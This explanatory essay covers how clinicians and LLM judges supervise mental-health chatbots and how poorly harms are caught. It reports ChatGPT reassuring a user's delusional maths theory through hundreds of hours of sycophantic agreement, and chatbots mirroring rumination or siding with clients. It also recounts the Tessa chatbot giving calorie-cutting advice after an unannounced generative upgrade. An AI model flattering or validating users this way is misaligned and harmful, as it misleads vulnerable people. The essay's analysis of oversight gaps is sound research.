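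In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists differed on what a good reply has to do. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as an adequate boundary. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again, and said there was no objective test for a good reply. Rater C put cultural context first and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. All three positions are defensible, and more training on the rating scales might not have changed them.

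This explanation fits the scores for boundaries very well. It is less certain for the other factors because nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than differences in outlook. Also, only one person held each outlook.

In the printed rubric, a 5 for severity or likelihood of harm means no foreseeable harm. Yet the paper describes Rater C as the rater who saw the most danger, because C gave the highest scores on these two factors, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. If C followed the rubric, C considered the replies nearly harmless and objected mainly to their missing disclaimers. This would also help explain the low ICCs, because raters have little real variation to agree on when nearly all replies are safe.

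### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a rubric called VERA-MH, which covers only how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Language models played ten users in 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots. Each conversation ran to at most 20 turns or 4,000 words. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation.

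The clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, each describing a chatbot behaviour, such as failing to ask a user who may be at risk about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined the chatbot's ratings on five dimensions: whether it detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. On each dimension, its behaviour was rated as best practice, as flawed but fairly safe, or as having a high potential for harm. A single seriously harmful behaviour was enough for the worst rating. A fourth option, "not relevant", was mainly for conversations without any sign of suicide risk.

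Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. The three clinicians were unanimous in 336 of 450 judgements (90 conversations on five dimensions). The published counts imply that in about 32 of the other 114 judgements (7% of the total), one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. The rubric makes such splits more likely because a different answer to one item can move a rating from best to worst.

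All the authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the rubric. The company also employs all six raters. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have agreed partly because they share the company's training and its rules for managing risk. The authors have published the conversations and ratings, so outside clinicians can repeat the exercise.

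### Why the results differ so much

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations |
| Subject | Many conditions, including suicide risk | Suicide risk only |
| Scoring | Eight qualities, each from 1 to 5 | 30 listed behaviours, converted into categories |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
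| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different outlooks | Six psychologists, counsellors and family therapists from one company |
| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The studies differ in every row, so the two alphas alone can't show which difference mattered. Other evidence helps to narrow it down.

The narrower subject is unlikely to explain the difference in agreement by itself, because Spring Health's clinicians agreed well on suicide risk, one of the subjects the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

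Raters also don't seem to need whole conversations to agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 64 single replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters that corrects for chance. The paper cites an earlier study in which two raters reached 0.96 when each message came with its own yes-or-no question.

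The type of question is therefore the best-supported explanation. People agree more on whether a specific thing happened than on how good or harmful a reply was. *VERA-MH* (2026), by the developers of the Spring Health rubric, similarly credits narrower questions and a fixed order of steps with helping to raise agreement. Agreement on broader judgements was also low in a larger group than the three psychiatrists. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated individual chatbot turns for concerning behaviour, and their ICC was 0.31.

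Training and a common employer may also have contributed to the agreement. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, so the feedback between batches did not improve agreement, though it may have kept agreement from falling further. Nobody knows how well the clinicians would have agreed without the initial training.

Alpha also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. Spring Health's clinicians gave the worst rating 24% of the time and best practice 31% of the time, so there were large differences in quality for them to agree on. Seriously harmful replies are much rarer in ordinary use, so alpha could be considerably lower there even if clinicians read just as carefully.

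A direct test would take fairly little work. New clinicians could rate the 90 published conversations twice, once with the behaviour form and once on the psychiatrists' five-point scales. At 240 words a minute, reading all 90 once would take at most 25 hours.

### What a list of faults leaves out

Raters A and C disagreed about disclaimers, a question that Spring Health's rubric decided in advance. It classes a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so clinicians only have to agree on whether the reminder is there. A service needs a rule like this to treat patients consistently, but whoever writes the rubric is making a clinical decision for every reviewer who uses it.

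One of the seven questions about psychosis counts any challenge to a delusion as a fault, yet Reese and colleagues also cite clinical guidance that encourages therapists to help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. Two raters can therefore agree perfectly that a reply challenged a delusion without knowing whether it should have.

Their raters also had no clinical training, although clinicians had helped to write the questions. This could make supervision cheaper, because a service could have less qualified readers check for the listed faults and leave the rest to clinicians. But it also means that high agreement on a list doesn't show that anyone exercised clinical judgement.

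A list can capture some omissions, which reviewers of finished drafts tend to overlook. The Spring Health form has an item on whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts, and an LLM judge using the form found a harmful failure to do so in half of the conversations. But the form covers only suicide risk, so the chatbot that congratulated a woman on skipping her sister's birthday dinner would get "not relevant" on all five dimensions. Someone could add an item about encouraging avoidance, but a reviewer would need the woman's treatment plan to apply it. Other harms develop too slowly to appear in any transcript. Rater A gave the example of "you're doing fine", which might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

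*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) classified harmful replies by the role that the AI counsellor plays. A perpetrator starts and carries out the harm, for example by insulting the client, while an enabler indirectly supports something harmful that the client has begun. The expert annotators agreed least on three combinations of role and harm, all of which involved enablers. In an example of one, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants and would be preferable to the prescribed medication. The counsellor answers that some people do prefer natural approaches. This is true and polite, but a client might take it as permission to stop the medication.

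Experts can also miss such replies. In another example, a client admits to staying out late and skipping classes, and the counsellor asks whether a future lawyer should behave like that. Lee and colleagues report that the annotators at first did not recognise the question as blame. If both had passed it, they would have been counted as agreeing on that reply, even though both were wrong.

### How far LLM judges can be trusted

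Services such as Grow use LLM judges to choose which conversations clinicians read, so conversations with problems the judges miss stay unread. In the Spring Health study, a GPT-4o judge received the same form as the clinicians, and its ratings agreed with their majority view with an alpha of 0.81. The clinicians' alpha with one another was lower, at 0.77, but this doesn't mean the judge was better than a clinician, because a majority view is steadier than any one person's and therefore easier to match. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so its ratings were much like those of an additional clinician.

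GPT-4o's ratings were unusually consistent, with an agreement of 0.98 across five readings of the same conversations. But the four judges in the study missed 15% to 23% of the highly harmful ratings given by the clinicians' majority. Because a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, they would keep missing the same kinds of fault.

The judge's agreement with clinicians also varied by chatbot. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model. The samples were small, and GPT-4o was partly judging itself. Still, clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, and during practice sessions they had found longer replies with several parts harder to rate consistently. A service that changes its chatbot should probably test its judge again.

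AI judges seem to do best on the same questions as people. In the psychosis study, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human raters perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. On whether a reply embellished the delusion, the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of only 0.34. That question matters because one chatbot in the study advised a user who saw green shadows to create a protective barrier against them. A service that used these judges to screen conversations could rely on them to find missing referrals but would need people to look for replies that build on a delusion.

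Percent agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with two experts on a set of mostly harmful replies and found agreement of 87% with one and 80% with the other, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39. The published figures imply that the first expert considered 82 of the 91 replies harmful, so a judge that called every reply harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time. When a second model judged the same counsellors' replies, the two models agreed on whether a reply was harmful in only 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the counsellor, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both judges were small, now-old models, but they also had a harder task than Spring Health's judges because they had to grade subtle harm on a scale.

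Human disagreement limits how well anyone can validate a judge. *TherapyGym* (2026) scores chatbots on a standard scale of CBT skills, and its judge's scores correlated with experts' at 0.56. A 1986 study of human raters had found a reliability of only 0.59 on the same scale. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the judge correlated with individual clinicians at 0.49, while clinicians correlated with one another at 0.41. Such a judge has probably learned something close to average clinical opinion. If most clinicians overlook a chatbot's gentle encouragement to avoid parties, the judge will miss it too and still look accurate, and a spot check by the same clinicians would not reveal the problem.

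Adding more LLM judges doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a study of general medical advice, compared four LLM judges with two clinicians on 50 replies. By the stricter clinician's standard, GPT-5.5 alone was too lenient on 17 replies. Passing a reply when at least two of the four judges approved it only reduced that number to 16. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved it, but so did using the best single judge. A therapy service could sensibly send a conversation to a clinician if any judge objects, provided its clinicians have time for the extra reading.

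### Software that supervises therapists

The same methods can assess human therapists. Supervisors seldom review whole sessions, because reviewing one often takes longer than the session. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), Pillai, Roach and colleagues, including Nicholas Jacobson of Therabot, had language models score transcripts of real CBT sessions with people who had psychotic disorders. The team reduced the scoring form's 60 items to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the therapist set an agenda. Two expert supervisors agreed at a kappa of 0.71, while the best models agreed with the experts at 0.46 to 0.50.

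That is too low for judging an individual therapist, but it may be enough to decide which sessions a supervisor should look at first. In a separate trial, the software scored CBT sessions clearly higher than supportive conversations on four of five CBT skills. Pillai and colleagues intend the software to help human supervisors and warn against using it alone to decide on certification or employment.

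Their software also writes advice for the therapist, and the ratings of that advice show the same contrast between listed behaviours and overall quality. Three mental health experts gave two versions of the advice the same average score, 4.62 out of 5, for how easily a therapist could act on it. When asked which version was better on that measure, their kappa was 0.15, and for clarity it was about zero. The high scores suggest that therapists would find the advice usable, but the experts' choices gave the developers almost no guidance on how to improve it.

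*Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Supervisor-in-the-Loop" tool in which the supervisor is a language model. The model recognised two counselling techniques in 95% of 22 test sessions but identified risk correctly in only 14 (64%). The team made the model's training labels by matching patterns in the text, so the high score may partly reflect how well the model learned those patterns. The sessions were also screening interviews by a virtual interviewer, which are easier to analyse than therapy.

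The tool ranks sessions by an urgency score:

*urgency* = (0.40*R* + 0.35*S* + 0.25(1 − *E*)) × (1 + *V*)

*R* is the patient's risk, *S* the severity of symptoms and *E* the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1, and *V* measures emotional swings during the session. A score above 0.7 alerts the supervisor immediately. Including experience makes sense because a novice is more likely to need help with a patient in danger. But a patient with a risk and severity of 0.9 who sees the most experienced therapist, and whose mood stays steady, scores only 0.675 and triggers no immediate alert. Sessions skip the formula if the software recognises that the patient has mentioned suicidal thoughts.

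Sharma and colleagues say the tool cuts the wait for triage from 72 hours to under 15 seconds. The 15 seconds are computing time, and a supervisor still has to open the alert and judge it. Because of automation bias, they recommend recording from the first day how often supervisors overrule the tool. A clinic would also need someone to reread a sample of the accepted recommendations, since supervisors who never overrule the tool may have stopped checking.

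## Therapists' record at noticing that patients are getting worse

A reviewer could judge every chatbot reply correctly and still not notice that the patient is getting worse. In an interview with the therapist Tony Rousmaniere, the psychologist Michael Lambert estimated that about 8% of adults leave human psychotherapy worse off than when they started, as do at least twice that share of children and adolescents. Some patients will presumably get worse in AI-driven therapy too. Researchers have tested whether therapists can identify such patients among clients they meet in person, and the therapists did poorly.

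### Forty therapists and 550 clients

Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical rule. Lambert (2015) describes the method in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*. Over three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 licensed professionals, who had about ten years' experience on average, made predictions for 550 clients. After each session, the therapist predicted whether the client would end treatment worse than at the start and judged whether the client was already worse. The researchers reminded the therapists that about 8% of clients deteriorate, which would be 44 of the 550.

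The clients filled in the OQ-45, a questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily life, scored from 0 to 180. A rise of 14 points counts as reliable worsening. The therapists knew this definition but didn't see the scores. The rule used the scores to compare each client's progress with that of earlier clients who had started out similarly distressed.

Forty clients were worse off at the end of treatment. The therapists had predicted this for three clients and were right about one, so they missed 39 of the 40. A trainee made the correct prediction, and the experienced professionals identified none of the clients who got worse. According to Lambert, the rule identified 36 of the 40.

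Accounts of the rule's performance differ slightly. According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, the rule identified 85% of the deteriorated clients by the third session and all of them by the end of treatment. Identifying all of them by the end is unsurprising, because the rule then had the scores that define deterioration. The third-session figure is more relevant to warning therapists. But de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022), in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, report that treatment lasted only 4.4 sessions on average, so many therapists would have had only one or two appointments left in which to act.

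The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the therapists. The rule had to predict a later score on a questionnaire from earlier scores on the same questionnaire, which the therapists never saw. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire. And if no client seemed more likely than not to deteriorate, therapists could be right most often by answering "no" every time. That would have been right for 510 clients, and the therapists were right for 509. A rule that caught 36 of the 40 but flagged a fifth of all clients would have been right for only 472. It would still be a far better safety check, because a needless conversation about progress does much less harm than a missed deterioration.

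This defence doesn't apply to the second question, which asked about the present. Lambert told Rousmaniere that the therapists recognised about 16 clients as being worse in a particular session than when they started therapy. According to his 2015 article, they also judged nearly 40% of clients to have improved even though those clients were reporting more symptoms.

### What therapists wrote in their notes

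Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, also examined whether therapists notice deterioration, but didn't ask them for predictions. At a university counselling centre, they picked sessions at which a client's OQ-45 score was at least 14 points worse than at the first appointment, and read the notes the therapist wrote afterwards. Only 15 of 70 notes (21%) recorded a worsening. Six gave just the questionnaire score, eight said that the client was unchanged or better, and 41 didn't mention progress.

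The researchers then looked at cases where worsening should have been easy to notice because the score had risen by 30 points or more from one session to the next. Therapists recorded worsening in 13 of 41 notes (32%).

Some therapists may have noticed the worsening without writing it down. But about four in ten would still have missed it even if all six who copied the score had noticed, along with half of the 41 who wrote nothing about progress. Noticing also didn't always lead to action. Among the 21 notes that recorded a worsening or a score, one described exploring it with the client and five described carrying on as before.

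Salisbury (2014), in *Predicting Youth Treatment Failure*, repeated the comparison in community services for children and adolescents. The clinicians didn't predict a single failure, and the statistical method did significantly better. A survey of Austrian therapists, *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, found that they also overestimated how many patients improved and underestimated how many got worse. Lambert thinks some of this optimism is necessary, since therapists who expected to fail would find it hard to stay committed.

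Therapists seem much better at describing their own work than at noticing when patients are getting worse. In *Clinicians' prediction and recall of therapeutic interventions* (Castonguay, Janis and colleagues, 2017), seven experienced therapists predicted after the third session which techniques they would use with each of 30 clients, and the predictions were fairly accurate. The study was small, and the therapists themselves reported what they had done. Still, it suggests that a supervisor may find it easier to tell whether a chatbot is doing CBT properly than whether the CBT is helping.

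### What a transcript reader has to go on

A clinician who reads an AI's transcripts has less information than these therapists had. She can't see that a patient has stopped washing his hair, hear that his voice has gone flat, or remember how he seemed months earlier. In Hatfield's survey of 36 therapists, seven said they learned of a deterioration from other people, and seven from missed appointments. A patient's relatives are unlikely to contact the reviewer of a chatbot. The reviewer could notice that a patient has stopped writing, but that doesn't necessarily mean he is getting worse, since Lambert estimates that about half of the people who drop out of therapy are satisfied with it.

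A clinician who supervises AI therapy by reading transcripts has some advantages over a treating therapist. The transcript is complete, so she can compare the first week with the sixth, whereas Hatfield and colleagues suspect that therapists forget how a client was doing several weeks and dozens of other sessions ago. She is also judging the software's results rather than her own, which should make her less inclined to see success, unless she works for the company that sells it. The 97.5% miss rate for therapists is therefore a poor estimate for transcript readers. They might do better, but only if they have time to compare weeks, and most forms of supervision have them read single messages or conversations.

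### Harm that builds up over weeks

Some harms become visible only in that comparison. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Slow harm | A typical reply | What reveals the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Growing dependence | A friendly answer at one in the morning | More and longer conversations, fewer mentions of friends |
| Reinforced rumination | A sympathetic summary of a worry | The same worry every week, with rising symptom scores |
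| Reassurance-seeking | "You did lock the door" | The same question at shorter and shorter intervals |
| Agreement with a delusion | Interest in an unusual idea | A firmer belief, and plans to act on it |

The third row describes a common problem in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Each reassuring reply from a chatbot is harmless on its own, but clinicians in a discussion published by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) point out that reassurance can reduce anxiety in the moment while strengthening the obsessive-compulsive cycle over time.

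Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, describe a 27-year-old woman with generalised anxiety disorder whose daily use of a chatbot for support reinforced her rumination, the habit of going over the same worries without resolving them. She had improved at six months, but by nine months her anxiety and depression scores were rising because the chatbot had increasingly mirrored her rumination instead of interrupting it. She then agreed to a higher dose of her antidepressant and began looking for a CBT therapist. This is a teaching case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a clinician who checked on her at six months would have recorded a success, and the Therabot trial followed its participants for only eight weeks, too short a time to detect a decline this late.

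If she had one conversation a day, she would have had about 270 by the ninth month. Auditors who sampled one conversation in fifty would have read five or six of hers, probably with different people reading them. For 100 such patients, they would read 540 conversations. With the same effort, a team could choose 60 patients at random and read one conversation from each of their nine months, in order. The team would cover fewer patients but would have a chance of noticing that someone was getting worse.

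Larger studies of prolonged use exist, although few involve patients. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven some of the use. Heavy use is a warning sign for a supervisor either way, and software can measure it without anyone reading the messages.

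*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who were developing delusions, in 128 conversations of 12 turns each across eight models, all now old. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about 37% of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the conversations they never offered one. They performed worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, which is also when a human reader would have most trouble seeing it.

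Some conversations run far longer than twelve turns. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later used software to classify 200 of ChatGPT's messages, and more than 85% showed unwavering agreement. A clinician reading along on the first day would have seen a man asking about the number pi. By the third week she would surely have been alarmed, but she might not have got that far, because ChatGPT's half of the conversation ran to over a million words and would take about 70 hours to read.

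The agreement in this case was extreme. A milder version, like the fault that made Grow's coach take clients' side in their quarrels, could continue for months without producing a reply that any reviewer would correct, especially since experts disagree so much about individual replies.

### What patients hide, and what they tell other chatbots

No clinician was reading that man's conversation, because he was using an ordinary ChatGPT account. A patient with a carefully supervised therapy chatbot can open another chatbot on the same phone, and the supervisor won't see what he writes there.

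The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, a report on a survey from April 2026, states that 35% of psychologists have patients who use AI as an additional mental health professional. It also reports that 36% saw patients becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% saw them developing distorted thinking or delusions. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said the patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* puts the share of psychologists with any patients who use AI at 77%.

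These are shares of psychologists, so a psychologist with one such patient counts as much as one with thirty. Only 1,242 of more than 22,000 invited psychologists responded, and those who worry about chatbots may have been more likely to respond. But the survey also misses every patient who never mentioned using one. Surveys of users avoid that problem, and McBain and colleagues (2025) found that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

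Patients hide things from human therapists too. When Blanchard and Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients in 2016, 93% said they had lied to their therapist about something. More than half had played down how bad they felt, and 31% had lied about suicidal thoughts. De Wilde Brand and colleagues describe a patient who had never talked with his therapist about his self-injury. The therapist found out only because a research assistant interviewed the patient every three months as part of routine monitoring.

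Clinicians are usually advised to ask patients about their use of AI. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper by Shaddy Saba and William Weeks, who want clinicians to ask about AI as they do about sleep or alcohol, without assuming that it is good or bad. According to Aspen Public Radio (2026), Saba and Weeks also suggest asking whether any conversations were unhelpful or problematic, and offering to explain the risks, including the loss of privacy. The journal's *Clinical Summary* of the article by Nadkarni and colleagues recommends finding out whether the chatbot is replacing professional care or time with other people.

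Asking takes a minute or two and seems well worth it. But the answer depends on the patient's own view, and a patient who finds the chatbot comforting may not see anything to report. The woman in the vignette would probably have praised hers at six months. A therapist could ask to look at a recent conversation together, if the patient is willing. For AI therapy without a human therapist, the company would have to include the question in a regular questionnaire and have someone read the answers.

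### Questionnaires that warn the clinician

The best-tested way to help therapists notice that patients are getting worse is to have patients regularly complete a symptom questionnaire and have software warn the therapist when a patient is doing worse than expected. One such questionnaire, the OQ-45, takes about five minutes. In Lambert's system, a flagged patient also answers 40 questions about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and recent events, and the therapist receives suggestions for addressing each problem.

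Lambert gives the example of a student who kept asking her therapist for his opinion on wedding dresses. A reviewer reading the transcript would have seen a chat about dresses, and the therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the software flagged her, and the second questionnaire showed that she lacked support. The therapist realised that her parents disapproved of the groom and that her mother was using every conversation about the wedding to create doubt, so he suggested a joint session with them.

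In six early studies by Lambert's group, 20.1% of flagged clients deteriorated when their therapists received no warning, compared with 5.5% when therapists received both the warning and the suggestions. The share who improved rose from 22.3% to 55.5%. The warnings' positive predictive value for deterioration was only 20% when therapists didn't receive them, but more than three-quarters of those flagged clients failed to improve, so most warnings were worth a therapist's attention.

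Later studies found much smaller benefits from feedback. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the meta-analyses. In the largest, which covers 58 studies, giving clinicians feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations across all patients and by 0.17 among those not on track. An effect of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen patient in the second group whose clinician got feedback would do better than one whose clinician didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. Meta-analyses of systems that add problem-solving suggestions found larger effects for patients not on track, from 0.35 to 0.49.

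These figures may overstate the benefit, because most studies measured success with the same questionnaire that the clinicians were watching, or understate it, because some clinicians ignored the feedback. De Jong and colleagues cite studies in which feedback had no effect, or possibly a harmful one, on patients with very severe disorders. They also cite research suggesting that warnings without advice on what to do can demoralise clinicians. The benefit is probably real but small, and it depends on someone knowing how to respond.

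Symptom scores can also mislead. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, about 20% of the patients who were reliably worse at the fourth session ended up reliably better, perhaps because therapy had made them face something painful. Other patients get worse without a change in their symptoms. *Deterioration in mental health*, a 2026 study of patients' own accounts, describes an overwhelming sense of depletion that symptom questionnaires don't capture. Patients can also hide things on a questionnaire, although Lambert believes they are more honest on paper than face to face. He told Rousmaniere about a patient who scored in the average range and took six months to reveal that she was cutting herself.

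The great advantage of questionnaires for AI-driven therapy is that nobody has to read the conversations. Lambert's system flags between 20% and 40% of clients, depending on the population, which would be 20,000 to 40,000 people in the hypothetical service with 100,000 users. If a clinician spent half an hour on each, reading some of the conversations and calling the patient, the work would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, compared with 153,000 hours to read everything once. That would require 42 to 83 full-time clinicians over eight weeks, far more than an alarm for suicide risk alone would, but most of the patients they reviewed would be ones who weren't getting better. The clinicians would also need the authority to act, for example by changing the chatbot's instructions for a patient or referring the patient to a human therapist.

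The evidence comes almost entirely from treatment by people. Neither the Therabot trial nor the Woebot trial compared patients with and without such warnings, and the questionnaire alerts for the chatbot Sona concerned suicidal thoughts, not slow progress. Hisler (2024) describes a closer case, in which a tool showed therapists in internet-delivered CBT a machine-learning prediction of each client's outcome. The therapists found it acceptable and clients used the programme more, but the only clinical benefit was a higher rate of reliable improvement in depression among clients who were not on track. Those clients still had a human therapist who could act on the prediction.

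A trial with a therapy chatbot would need about 540 off-track patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. Finding that many would mean enrolling between 2,700 and 5,400 users, and Grow's coach has many times that number.

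## The Tessa chatbot, whose software changed while in use

What clinicians learn about a chatbot's behavior and weaknesses may be out of date once its software changes. Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with replies that experts had written in advance. In 2022 the company that ran it added generative AI. The charity that offered Tessa to the public says it did not know about the change until May 2023, when the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people who asked about eating disorders.

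### A script that experts had checked

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere had an online CBT program called Student Bodies, which worked better when a person guided users through it. Paying moderators for a large population would have cost too much, so they developed Tessa as a cheaper substitute. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues turned the program into eight text conversations on subjects such as media images and critical comments (*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, 2022). Tessa ran on a platform from X2AI (later renamed Cass), whose software could classify a user's message as positive, negative or unclear and pick a prepared reply to match. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. That may be right, but the experts could still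 read the prepared replies before any user did.

Scripted replies could also do harm. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was awesome she could recognise such a moment. Another user gave "Don't eat" as her healthy eating goal, and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

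The team found these replies by reading transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. They read more than 150,000 messages in no more than 60 hours and rewrote the problematic replies. From March 2020 on, they found only minor errors. Chan and colleagues advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts even after finishing a program, because later changes can introduce new faults. In January 2020, for example, a new reminder message broke the command that let users opt out.

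Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, then randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more with Tessa, by about 0.2 standard deviations at three and six months. The odds of still being free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with Tessa (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. Nicholas Jacobson of Therabot was an author of both papers.

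### How diet advice reached users

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had helped to fund the research, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. It offered the chatbot to visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not seem to have one already. Cass ran the software for free. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022. The component could compose answers that nobody had written, and Michiel Rauws, the company's chief executive, called it an "enhanced question and answer feature" in an interview for Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

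In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation, made the first known complaint. Her screenshots showed Tessa urging her to eat fruit instead of an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws says it was part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, says her team never wrote it. Rauws also says that early in 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

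In May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently unionised, drew many people to its website. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that over the next 35 minutes Tessa recommended counting calories, weighing herself daily, losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Such advice is dangerous for someone with anorexia, though doctors might give similar advice to some patients. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, tried Tessa and got the same weight-loss target.

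NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's report, then deleted its statement when evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

Tessa had been on NEDA's website for 15 months when NEDA suspended it, and the generative feature had been running for at least five of those months. Some later accounts make the episode sound much shorter. For example, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues write in *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) that NEDA replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot and suspended it five days later.

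Nobody has published a count of the earlier users who received such advice. Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over the holiday weekend before the suspension. Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to NEDA. That can't be quite right, because NEDA had passed on Ostroff's screenshots seven months earlier. Thompson had told The Daily Dot that Tessa had just over 2,500 users.

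### What NEDA and Cass say they knew

NEDA's explanation changed as it learned more. In a statement to Cheddar News, it said someone had hacked Tessa and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". It told The Daily Dot it was trying to fix a bug. When The Wall Street Journal first asked Rauws about generative AI, he said some of the company's chatbots had it but did not say whether Tessa did. He later confirmed the 2022 upgrade and said NEDA's contract allowed it. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

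Both accounts could be true. A contract can permit upgrades without requiring the vendor to announce them, and NEDA could have forwarded a complaint about an answer without realising that the software had generated it. The contract would show whether Cass was entitled to make the change, but not whether anyone at NEDA understood what the change meant.

In any case, none of the people responsible for Tessa found the fault. Outsiders did, by asking it questions.

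### Supervision divided among three organisations

Patients were using a different system from the one the experts had approved, and no single organisation could see a problem with Tessa, recognise it and act in time. The university researchers would have recognised the diet advice as a problem immediately, but Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development and didn't see the new replies. Cass had the messages and, according to Rauws, could fix a reported flaw in less than an hour, but it relied on others to report flaws. NEDA could shut Tessa down within a day, but believed that the original script was still running.

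The earlier complaints were a chance to find out that Tessa's software had changed. Correcting individual answers was reasonable when Tessa was fully scripted, because deleting a bad line from a script removes the fault for good. But software that generates answers might produce many similar ones, and correcting one may leave the others untouched. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team and Cass can't agree on who wrote a sentence about snacks, so they evidently had no shared record of the approved script.

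At the pace of the 2020 review, reading all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend would have taken only ten hours. The researchers also had the unusual advantage of having written the script, so any unfamiliar sentence would have been suspicious. Software can also check a scripted chatbot by comparing every outgoing message with the approved list and raising an alarm at the first one that isn't on it.

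### Why reading conversations rarely reveals an update

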